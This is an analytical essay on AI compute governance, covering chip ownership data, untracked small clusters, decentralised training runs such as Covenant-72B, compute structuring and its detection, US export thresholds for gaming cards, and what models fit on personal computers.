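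The 71% is a share of ownership, so it includes computing power that the owners don't rent to customers. Meta owns a large part of it but has no cloud business, so most of its chips have no outside customers to check. Google divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, its products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI can't tell whether the hyperscalers use more of their computing power for customers, for their own AI research or for products such as advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) separately estimates who uses AI chips, but it covers only five of the largest developers.

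Other owners held the remaining 29%, roughly 5.8 million H100-equivalents. They include some large companies, such as CoreWeave, Tesla, xAI (about 550,000) and companies in China. About a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia's chips belongs to owners for whom Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown. That is at least 2.5 million H100-equivalents, since Nvidia's chips make up most of the world total. Neoclouds may own more than half of it. Many of the other owners are national projects to build up a country's own AI capacity, which accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. These are often neoclouds too, since companies usually own the chips even when a government champions the project.

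Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. Its middle estimate is that Chinese customers have lawfully bought 400,000 Nvidia chips since 2022. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through companies that assemble servers, or through smaller cloud companies in Asia. Some of the chips missing from the ownership figures are therefore also chips that evaded export controls.

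### Why small sites are missing from the data

Sales figures show roughly who owns the chips, but not where they are or how many are in the same place. A company with 1,000 H100s might have one cluster or twenty. To find clusters, researchers have to look for individual sites.

Pilz and colleagues did this for more than 500 systems built between 2019 and early 2025. They ran automated web searches for phrases such as "GPU cluster", used a language model to pick out the names and chip counts, and checked the results by hand. They added machines from existing lists, such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. In 2025, companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the dataset, and governments and universities owned about 15%. The public share had been about 60% in 2019. The United States had about three-quarters of the total.

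But the systems they found made up only 10–20% of the capacity they were looking for. Coverage was also very uneven. They found about 43% of Meta's H100s and none of Apple's. Governments tend to publish more about their computers than companies do, so the public sector's true share may be lower still.

The researchers deliberately left out small clusters. To be included, a system needed at least 1% of the computing power of the world's largest at the time, which in March 2025 meant about 2,000 H100s. The minimum was lower in earlier years, when the largest systems were smaller, so a cluster of 750 H100s could have qualified in 2023. For later additions, Epoch AI's *Inclusion* criteria set the minimum at 1,000 H100s. A 750-H100 cluster that started up in 2025 would be missing even if its owner had advertised it.

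Clusters somewhat above the minimum are also easy to miss. Pilz and colleagues note that a big cloud company may gain attention from announcing its largest machine but gains nothing from listing the smaller ones. Their searches probably also missed announcements in languages other than English and Chinese, and some Chinese owners have reason to avoid American regulators' attention.

Epoch AI has since retired that dataset, according to its *GPU Clusters* page, and replaced it with a data-centre database built from satellite images, permits and other public documents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the new database puts its coverage at 46% of the world's running AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage improved greatly because the project concentrated on very large sites, mostly in the United States. When the project started, 13 of these sites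 already held about 15% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Satellite images are much less help in finding a few dozen servers in an ordinary office building, and no comprehensive public database of data-centre locations exists to fill the gap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

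Nobody seems to have counted the world's small clusters. Pilz and colleagues expect that the vast majority of AI chips are in systems above their cut-off, with some going to individuals and small research groups. That is plausible, since the hyperscalers usually install thousands of chips at a time, but they have not measured it. They also group chips by building rather than by customer, so a hall with 20,000 chips counts as one large system even if 300 customers share it. Neither the sales data nor the site data can therefore show how many people rent a small cluster from a large provider.

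### A small share of a very large total

Even a small untracked percentage can be a lot of computing power. One per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, as much as Colossus had in March 2025. A tenth of a per cent is 20,000, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, so the same percentage will soon represent many more chips.

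Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an international agreement to stop large training runs could fail even if governments kept track of nearly all chips, because the rest might be enough for one large secret run. He accepts that most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres and would be fairly easy to track.

The argument is stronger when the untracked chips are in one place, such as a hidden government facility, than when they are scattered. If 400 organisations each have 500 H100s, together they own as many chips as Colossus had, but each has its own work to do, and no one can use the chips as a single machine without connecting them over the internet. A scattered 1% matters more if one small cluster can do serious harm, for instance by running a dangerous model.

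How much this gap matters also depends on what the oversight is for. Barnett himself says that comprehensive monitoring is less relevant to governments that will accept much less assurance, as they do under rules based on legal liability or companies' own reports. California can learn a lot from the largest developers' reports even if it misses 1% of the world's chips, but the same gap would be too large for a ban on dangerous training.

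### Four clusters, four different gaps

A university cluster of 200 H100s could supply about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, a quarter of the EU's threshold for the strictest duties, so it is small under nearly every rule in the table. The university owns and runs the cluster but acts somewhat like a provider, because researchers need accounts and queue for time. If it sells spare capacity to a start-up, it becomes a provider. Publicly owned machines sometimes serve companies. Pilz and colleagues think that the French company Mistral probably trained Mistral Large, another of the 25 largest runs on their list, on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. Oversight of such a cluster therefore has to consider its users as well as its owner.

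A hospital might have 16 H100s in two servers, which it uses to analyse scans without sending patients' data elsewhere. In theory, a model trained on them could exceed the EU's rough compute threshold for general-purpose models, but a model that only reads scans isn't general-purpose. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to leave this kind of computing alone. However, someone else could use two identical servers to run a model that helps plan a cyberattack, and a rule based on the number of chips would apply equally to both owners.

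Whether a regional rental firm falls below the thresholds can depend on whether one measures the firm or its customers. Air Street Press' investor-published *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists E2E Networks in India with 1,024 chips. If they are at least as fast as H100s, a single customer who rented them all for a year could train a model above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and the firm would need to watch the American limit if it served Chinese companies. If 20 customers rent about 50 chips each, all of them are small, but only the firm knows how its chips are divided.

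Military data centres can escape oversight even when they are large, because governments can keep them secret. The largest government-owned system that Pilz and colleagues found was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research for the US government. It had 22% of the computing power of Colossus, equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, and people know this because the laboratory publishes it. Barnett warns that governments may hold many more AI chips at secret military sites and refuse to let anyone track them. Lowering a threshold would not bring those chips under oversight. Even a government that had counted them honestly would have to convince its rivals that it had no others.

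## Training divided among sites or providers

The 400 organisations with 500 H100s each could not use the usual training methods to train one model together, because internet connections are far too slow for them. Newer methods send much less data, and a group of at least 70 participants has used one to train a model with more compute than GPT-3 required.

### Different reasons to divide a training run

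Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, complain that policy debates often confuse arrangements that raise quite different problems.

A large company may link several of its own data centres to train one model. The usual reason is electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 at well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is very hard to get in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several sites, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Engineers call these links *scale-across* networks, and Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are all developing them. Smaller companies have started linking sites too. DriveNets (2026), which sells the networking equipment, announced that it had joined two clusters 52 miles apart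 for the compute provider WhiteFiber. Linking sites in this way hides little from a regulator, because one known company runs them all and the American rule on remote access already counts linked data centres together.

*Decentralised training* means training one model on machines in many places, connected over the ordinary internet. The machines usually belong to different people or companies, who hope to build a model that none of them could afford alone. The best-known projects recruit openly and have published their models' weights.

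*Compute structuring* means dividing a workload among providers or sites so that each part stays below a threshold. The name comes from banking, where some people split a large cash deposit into smaller ones because American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes the equivalent for AI, in which a customer breaks one training run into smaller jobs, to run one after another or side by side, and gives them to different accounts or providers. The technique can be the same as in decentralised training, but the purpose of structuring is to stay below the threshold, so a start-up that rents from three clouds because none of them has enough free chips isn't structuring.

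What a developer gains by dividing a training run among sites or providers depends on what the threshold measures. The EU and California count all the compute used to train a model, wherever the chips were. Dividing the run therefore doesn't remove the developer's duties, but it does make violations harder to detect. A capacity threshold, such as the American one for remote access, is easier to avoid, because the rule may no longer apply if the developer divides the work among unconnected companies.

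### Why training needed one site

Most large training runs use *data parallelism*. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works through its own share of the data and calculates how every parameter should change. The groups then average their results, so all the copies stay identical, and move on to the next batch. After every batch, the groups exchange an amount of data about as large as the model itself.

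Epoch AI worked out what this would mean over a home internet connection in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. The update for each parameter takes 32 bits, each machine has to send its own updates and receive the combined ones, and a typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits per second. One exchange would take:

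2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 7.2 × 10⁵ seconds, or about 8 days

DeepSeek's training needed about 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would last more than 5,000 years. Distance also causes delays. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that light travels through optical fibre at two-thirds of its normal speed, and that each extra connection along the way adds to the delay. Developers therefore put their chips in one building and joined them with special high-speed cables.

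### What the newer methods changed

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets each site train its own copy of the model alone for many batches. The sites then average the changes they have each made since the shared starting point and resume training from the result. According to Epoch AI, the sites could train for up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss in the model's performance, which cuts the traffic between them by a factor of 500.

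Later methods also shrink each message. A site can round its numbers to fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later exchange. The start-up Covenant AI did both to train Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe as the largest decentralised run of its kind. Participants exchanged updates every 30 batches. Out of every 4,096 values they sent only 64, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits to record its position. Compared with sending every value at 32 bits, each message shrank by a factor of:

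(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Together with the longer gaps between messages, this reduced the traffic about 4,400 times.

With DiLoCo and Covenant AI's method, every participant still has to hold the whole model, which takes far more memory than a home computer has. An alternative is to split the model, so that each machine holds only some of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next machine. This suits large models fairly well, because the amount of calculation grows faster with model size than the amount of data to pass on. The start-up Pluralis used this approach to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards around the world. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a method in which no machine has to train the whole model.

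*Reinforcement learning* is easier to divide. In this later stage of training, the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts takes much of the compute, and separate machines can do it with slightly outdated copies of the model. For INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that produced attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. Most of the compute therefore went to inference, which a rule aimed at training might not cover.

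It is unclear how much INTELLECT-2 gained from its decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, but they can't tell whether the decentralised method was the cause.

### What a divided run loses

Some of the loss comes from chips waiting while participants exchange updates. Participants training INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 2024 model, worked for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for about 8 minutes, so their chips were working about 82% of the time. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of work followed by 70 seconds of exchange, which means the chips were working 94.5% of the time.

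Splitting the model itself seems to reduce chip efficiency more. Pluralis's public dashboard for a training run of an 8-billion-parameter model showed the chips achieving 20.5% of their peak speed, compared with 40% for a similar model on a single server with eight H100s.

The model also learns less from the same amount of calculation, because its copies diverge while they train separately. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Extending that pattern suggests that 10,000 sites would need about six times as many FLOP as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. Nobody has trained a model at close to 10,000 sites with DiLoCo, so the real penalty could be quite different.

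A developer can make up for these losses with more chips or more time, but a company that can afford a large cluster has little reason to. Even Prime Intellect, which set out to make decentralised training work, used a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project than INTELLECT-2.

### The public runs so far

The table lists the main public runs that trained a model from scratch and for which the numbers of parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*) are known. The FLOP figures are calculated with the 6 × *N* × *D* rule.

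| Model | Reported | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Approved participants; up to 14 machines with 112 H100s |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Open to anyone; at least 70 in all, about 17 at a time |
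| Pluralis-13B (Pluralis) | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | Home computers, cloud customers and small rental firms |

Training Covenant-72B took about 1.5 times as much compute as GPT-3 and about one-eightieth as much as Llama 3.1 405B. A single cluster of 500 H100s could do the same amount of computation in about four weeks. The run was well below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for the EU's strictest duties, but above the EU's approximate threshold for a general-purpose model.

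The gap to the frontier is much wider. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest centralised ones, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, released three months later, falls within Epoch AI's range for decentralised runs, so it did not narrow the gap.

Covenant-72B performed respectably for its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, while Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained in a data centre on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did somewhat worse on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their data and training recipes. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and improvements in training data since then could easily hide a loss of quality from decentralised training.

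0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant-72B's record, claiming in a March press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025 over one-gigabit-per-second connections. But a model's size does not show how much training it received, and at the time of the release 0G Labs was only starting a public retraining that would let outsiders check the result.

Pluralis-13B is the newest run in the table but used only about a hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* calls it a systems test. Decentralised networks also produce finished products by modifying existing models. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a chat model that the company fine-tuned entirely on its own network of data-centre machines, which communicated over the open internet.

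These projects depend less on volunteers with home computers than their descriptions might suggest. Covenant AI expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, the equivalent of a data-centre server. Pluralis supplied 92% of the computing power for the 8-billion-parameter run, and outside contributors supplied the rest.

The projects can also still be controlled. Kryś and colleagues warn that there might be no way to shut down a network with no central coordinator, because its machines would check one another's work and carry on if some of them failed. They found in 2025 that no training network had fully reached that state. Anyone could join Covenant-72B without approval, but validation software scored the contributions and chose which to use. The participants exchanged their updates through storage at Cloudflare, an American company, so an authority that wanted to stop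 the run would have known whom to contact.

### How large decentralised runs could become

Epoch AI calculates that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that it will do so by 2030. It expects that combining existing methods can solve the bandwidth problem, though many of these methods remain untested at scale. It thinks persuading enough people to contribute chips will be harder.

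Epoch AI uses two earlier projects to estimate how many chips a decentralised network might attract, and thinks such networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. A network that fast could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's participants own about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

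Both comparisons are rough. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training are very different kinds of work, so Folding@home's speed does not directly show how fast a similar network could train AI. The Bitcoin figure is based on the assumption that a training network could pay its participants as well as Bitcoin does.

Recent growth has also been slower than the long-run trend. Between INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, compute grew eightfold in 15 months, which is about five times a year and no faster than the frontier. At that rate decentralised training would never catch up. The 20-fold trend starts from the tiny experiments of 2020, which were easier to scale up than today's larger runs.

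Decentralised runs could still exceed legal thresholds long before they reach the frontier. A network as fast as Folding@home could train a model using twice the EU's compute threshold, and one with Bitcoin's resources could use 30 times California's. Even if the compute used by the largest decentralised run grew fivefold a year, it would pass the EU's threshold about two years after Covenant-72B. The developer laws would still apply to such a model, but a regulator might have to decide which of several dozen contributors counts as the developer.

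### Whether divided training defeats thresholds

Dean Ball, an American policy writer, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that developers could avoid customer checks by dividing a training run. He was writing after the governor of California had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made data centres check the identity of customers who used enough compute to train a very large model. Ball reasoned that checking every customer would be a huge burden, so any such rule needs a threshold, and an evader can use that threshold to work out exactly how small to make each part of a training run.

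Ball was not worried about OpenAI or its main rivals, which have little reason to hide. He was unsure whether developers could split a training run among data centres belonging to different companies, or among different types of chips, and he thought it unlikely that AI training would ever resemble Folding@home. The public runs INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B have since shown that machines with different owners can train one model, though at a small fraction of frontier scale.

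His argument applies only where the customer checks themselves have a size threshold. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal set no minimum size for its identity checks, so a foreign customer who split a job among American cloud providers would have had to identify itself to each of them. The providers would still have had no way to tell that the pieces were parts of one job.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on compute governance, told Transformer that such fears were overstated. Splitting a frontier run among smaller data centres does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and only about a dozen companies own enough, even across all their sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever they installed the chips. A government programme for sharing providers' usage records could catch a customer who splits a run among several providers. A secret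 network of sites would also be difficult to build, because connecting them would take large, visible fibre projects.

Kryś and colleagues agree that computing power will remain important, because the new methods change how developers can arrange their chips without changing how many they need, and the largest companies can adopt any method that proves useful. They therefore expect export controls on chips to remain valuable.

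The reply is convincing for frontier models, but most thresholds are much lower than the frontier. About 800 H100s running for a year can reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, and far more than a dozen companies own or rent out that many. Ball's objection is therefore strongest against fixed thresholds that frontier models now far exceed. The fibre argument has also weakened, because Covenant-72B's participants needed only ordinary internet connections. Transformer's article itself warns that reinforcement learning may remove the need for large sites and heavy fibre links.

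The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* examines how feasible it would be to evade registration and monitoring by spreading training over scattered hardware. It recommends countermeasures including whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its computing power.

### Detecting structured workloads

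Seferis and Fist propose that providers look for structuring in the records they already keep, without reading a customer's code or data. The provider would first sort jobs by three measurements: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. It would classify a job that exceeds the cutoffs for all three as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two as possible training. The cutoff for total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, because each job may be part of a larger training run. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest a cutoff of 10²⁴.

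The next step is to add up each customer's suspicious jobs. Jobs that run one after another count together, since each could continue from where the last stopped, and so do simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within a few years, somebody inspects the customer. The aim is only to slow evaders down. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, and they would regard stretching that to three years or more as success, since the model would be outdated by then.

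For jobs at different providers, the method also needs customer checks to identify accounts with the same owner, and it needs providers to share reports with one another or send them to a central body. Seferis and Fist think this is manageable because fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. But a provider that hosts only part of a run can be much smaller. A job of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 80 H100s for a year, which many small rental firms could supply. A scheme limited to the ten largest providers would therefore miss jobs that the method is supposed to count.

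False alarms could be a larger problem than they expect. They accept unnecessary inspections in order to miss fewer real cases, and expect the burden to be small because few customers can afford frontier training. However, a company that runs a finished model for millions of users also performs an enormous number of operations, which would count as possible training under their rules. They have not tested the method on real frontier workloads, and they note that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent such training.

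Seferis and Fist concede that the method would fail if the parts of a model could train with hardly any exchange of data, and that many small parts would be harder to detect than a few large ones. They consider this unlikely for frontier models, because even a thousandfold cut in traffic would leave a large and regular flow between the sites. Covenant AI's 4,400-fold cut is larger, but it was for a model much smaller than those at the frontier. Seferis and Fist say that if the traffic became too small to notice, regulators might need chips that can prove what they have been used for.

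Kryś and colleagues are less confident about detection. They agree that providers might recognise a divided run from the amount of data it exchanges and the internet addresses it contacts, but expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try structuring. In 2025, they judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with it.

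## Consumer graphics cards and personal computers

A model running on someone's own computer does not appear in providers' records. *Consumer hardware* means graphics cards and computers sold to individuals, not chips sold for data centres. The boundary is hard to draw because manufacturers often put the same chip in both kinds of product.

### One chip in several products

Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, cost under $2,500 in August 2025. It may stay at the top for a while, since Wccftech's *AI Has Taken Over the Consumer GPU Market* (2026) reports that Nvidia has delayed its next generation of gaming cards beyond 2027. Nvidia also uses the RTX 5090's chip, the GB202, in the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, a data-centre card with 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 on the gaming card.

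Gaming cards differ more from the largest AI chips in networking. H100s in the same server exchange data over dedicated links at up to 900 gigabytes per second. The RTX 5090 has no such links, so several of them in one computer have to exchange data through its ordinary expansion slots, at about a seventh of that speed.

Since 2017, Nvidia's licence for the software that runs its gaming cards has prohibited using that software in data centres, except for blockchain processing. The licence is a private contract that protects Nvidia's sales of more expensive chips, and it does not limit what people do with AI at home.

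### How US export rules draw the line

Export officials need a firmer boundary because they want to keep the best AI chips from China without stopping the sale of gaming cards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the technical tests for controlled chips. A data-centre chip now falls under the strictest controls if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its *performance density* (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. For a chip not designed or marketed for data centres, only the 4,800 limit applies.

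Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 as performing 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That figure assumes that the chip can skip half of the calculations because they involve zeros. The export rule ignores this shortcut, so the card's TPP is:

3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 ≈ 6,704

This is above the limit. In 2025, Nvidia introduced a reduced version for China, the RTX 5090 D, which it advertises at 2,375 trillion operations:

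2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090 D | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main market | Gaming | Gaming, in China | Data centres |
| Memory | 32 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory speed | 1.8 TB per second | 1.8 TB per second | 3.4 TB per second |
| TPP | 6,704 | 4,750 | 15,832 |

The Chinese card is just under the limit that applies to gaming cards. Its chip has an area of about 750 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 6.3. That is high enough that Nvidia would need a licence to export the card to China if it marketed it for data centres.

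Exporters can send gaming cards above the limit to China under an exception that doesn't cover data-centre chips above the limit, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* (November 2024 version). They have to notify the bureau and provide a data sheet or similar document showing whether the product is for data centres or consumers. Each notification can cover only one end user, according to the bureau's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*. That would work for a sale to a laboratory, but hardly for sales to thousands of gamers, which may be one reason why Nvidia made a slower card instead.

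The RTX 5090 D is 29% slower than the RTX 5090 at AI work but has the same amount of memory, so it can run any model that fits on the RTX 5090. A later Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D V2, has only 24 gigabytes of memory. The export limit also applies to each card separately, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls alone cannot stop a buyer from combining many slower chips.

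### What fits on one machine

To run a model at a useful speed, a graphics card generally has to hold all its weights in memory. The memory they need is:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights with 16 or 8 bits per parameter. Users can round them to 4 bits, a step called *quantisation*, usually with a small loss of quality. A model with 30 billion parameters then needs:

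(30 × 10⁹) × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 × 10⁹ bytes, or 15 GB

This fits on one RTX 5090. A model with a trillion parameters needs:

10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 × 10⁹ bytes, or 500 GB

Holding those weights would take 16 of the cards. Each card can draw 575 watts, and an ordinary American household circuit supplies about 1,800 watts, enough for two or three.

Besides the weights, the card stores intermediate results for the text it has processed so far, called the *key-value cache*. Epoch AI allows about 7 gigabytes for this cache with a text of 8,000 tokens, 2 gigabytes for other software, and slightly more than 4 bits per parameter. On these assumptions, the 30-billion-parameter model needs about 25 gigabytes, which is too much for the previous top gaming card, the 24-gigabyte RTX 4090. Epoch AI puts the largest practical model at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090.

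Longer texts lower these limits. *Reasoning models*, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, can average 20,000 tokens per answer. Epoch AI estimates that at that length the cache would grow to about 16 gigabytes, and the 30-billion-parameter model would no longer fit on the RTX 5090 unless the user compressed the cache.

Some personal computers have much more memory than a gaming card. Apple's most expensive laptops let the graphics processor use up to 128 gigabytes. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that fits on such a machine. The model has 284 billion parameters, and the compressed file is 80.8 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. Such heavy compression reduces quality more than lighter compression does, although the person who made the file kept the most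 sensitive parts of the model at 8 bits.

Memory speed limits how fast a model can generate text. To produce each token, the processor has to read every parameter the model uses for that token. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits requires reading about 40 gigabytes per token, so a laptop that reads 546 gigabytes per second cannot produce more than about 13 tokens per second. The laptop post reports 8 to 12. Mixture-of-experts models are much faster because the processor reads only the active parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token, and runs at 40 to 60 tokens per second on the same laptop.

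By the same calculation, an RTX 5090 running a 30-billion-parameter model could produce at most 120 tokens per second for one user, or about 10 million a day. That is plenty for one person, but a company serving millions of customers would need a data centre.

### How long frontier performance takes to arrive

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far the best models that fit on one gaming card were behind the best models of any kind. It collected scores for open-weight models below the size limits for the RTX 4090 and, after its release, the RTX 5090. It fitted one trend line to the best of these models and another to frontier models, then calculated the average gap between the lines in months.

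| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |

OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond. In July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that fits on an RTX 5090, scored 74%. By then, the best closed model had reached 87%.

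The four results are not fully independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two question-based tests. The lag is longest when measured by user preferences, but that gap was also closing, because the small models gained 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

Epoch AI doesn't appear to have repeated the measurement for single cards. It has more recently estimated that open-weight models of any size have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. For smaller machines, the best newer evidence is the laptop post from May 2026, which uses a later version of the Artificial Analysis index. In October 2025, the best model that a 128-gigabyte laptop could run scored 33. The following April, Alibaba released Qwen3.6 27B, which scored 46 and takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits. A single gaming card could therefore run a better model than a laptop with four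 times its memory could run six months earlier.

Hardware had little to do with this progress. Apple's top laptops had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout the two years that the post covers, while the best score rose from 10 to 47. The post describes this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 40 on such an index does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20. Still, delays to new gaming cards would not stop the gains, because developers would keep releasing better models for the cards people already own.

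### What a matching score leaves out

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Compression may also add slightly to the lag. Epoch AI's memory limits assume 4-bit versions of the open models, but it took most of their GPQA scores from Artificial Analysis, which tests models at full precision, according to the laptop post. The post estimates that 4-bit versions usually lose one to three points on the index.

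Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to useful work. Reuel and colleagues note that benchmarks favour what is easy to measure and may poorly predict how models perform in real settings. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on its general capabilities index. According to *Our latest work*, none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Since even the leading models fell short on these tasks, a small model that matches an older leader's benchmark score may be further behind in practice than the score suggests.

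The size of the machine also matters. An *agent*, a model that carries out a long task by itself, needs memory to keep track of files, instructions and earlier results. The laptop post reports that models slow down by 30% to 50% once the text grows beyond about 10,000 tokens. A data centre can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, which a home computer cannot do however good the model is.

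### Inference, fine-tuning and training at home

A single personal computer can run models well, within its limits on memory and speed, but fine-tuning them is harder because it takes more memory. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer stores the weights, the proposed change to each one, and a running record of past changes. Fine-tuning all the parameters of a 30-billion-parameter model this way would take about 480 gigabytes, nearly as much as running a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter.

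Some fine-tuning methods need much less memory than retraining the whole model. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington published QLoRA, which stores the original weights in 4-bit form and trains only a much smaller set of added parameters. They used it to fine-tune a 33-billion-parameter model on a single 24-gigabyte gaming card in less than 12 hours. One person can therefore adapt a fairly capable model at home, though with less freedom than a company that can retrain every parameter.

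Training from scratch is a different matter. An RTX 5090 has about 42% of the TPP of an H100. If it also averaged 40% of its peak speed, which is generous for a gaming card, a year of continuous training would give:

0.42 × (1.26 × 10²²) ≈ 5.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, that is enough to train a model with one billion parameters on about 880 billion tokens. Matching GPT-3's training compute would take 60 years, and reaching the EU's approximate threshold for a general-purpose model, 10²³ FLOP, would take about 19. Pools of consumer machines like the one Pluralis organised can do more, but they need coordination.

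Ignoring a single home computer barely weakens a compute threshold for training. The oversight gap is in inference and light fine-tuning, which start from a model that somebody else paid to train.

### Whether to leave home computers alone

The number of machines is a strong argument for exempting them from oversight. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), billions of people have access to open models that run on a personal computer. Most of them don't own a $2,500 graphics card, so the measured lag doesn't apply directly to them. But an 8-billion-parameter model needs only about 4 gigabytes for its weights at 4 bits, and in May 2025 one such model from DeepSeek scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as the best closed models of the previous autumn. To cover every machine that can run such a model, an authority would have to include ordinary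 laptops.

People use nearly all of these machines for harmless purposes such as games, video editing, design and science. Some run AI at home because they don't want to send private documents to a company. Reuel and colleagues warn that tools for monitoring the hardware behind the largest models could also be used for unreasonable surveillance of individuals. Even very intrusive monitoring might reveal little, because a model can perform much the same arithmetic for a harmless question as for a dangerous one.

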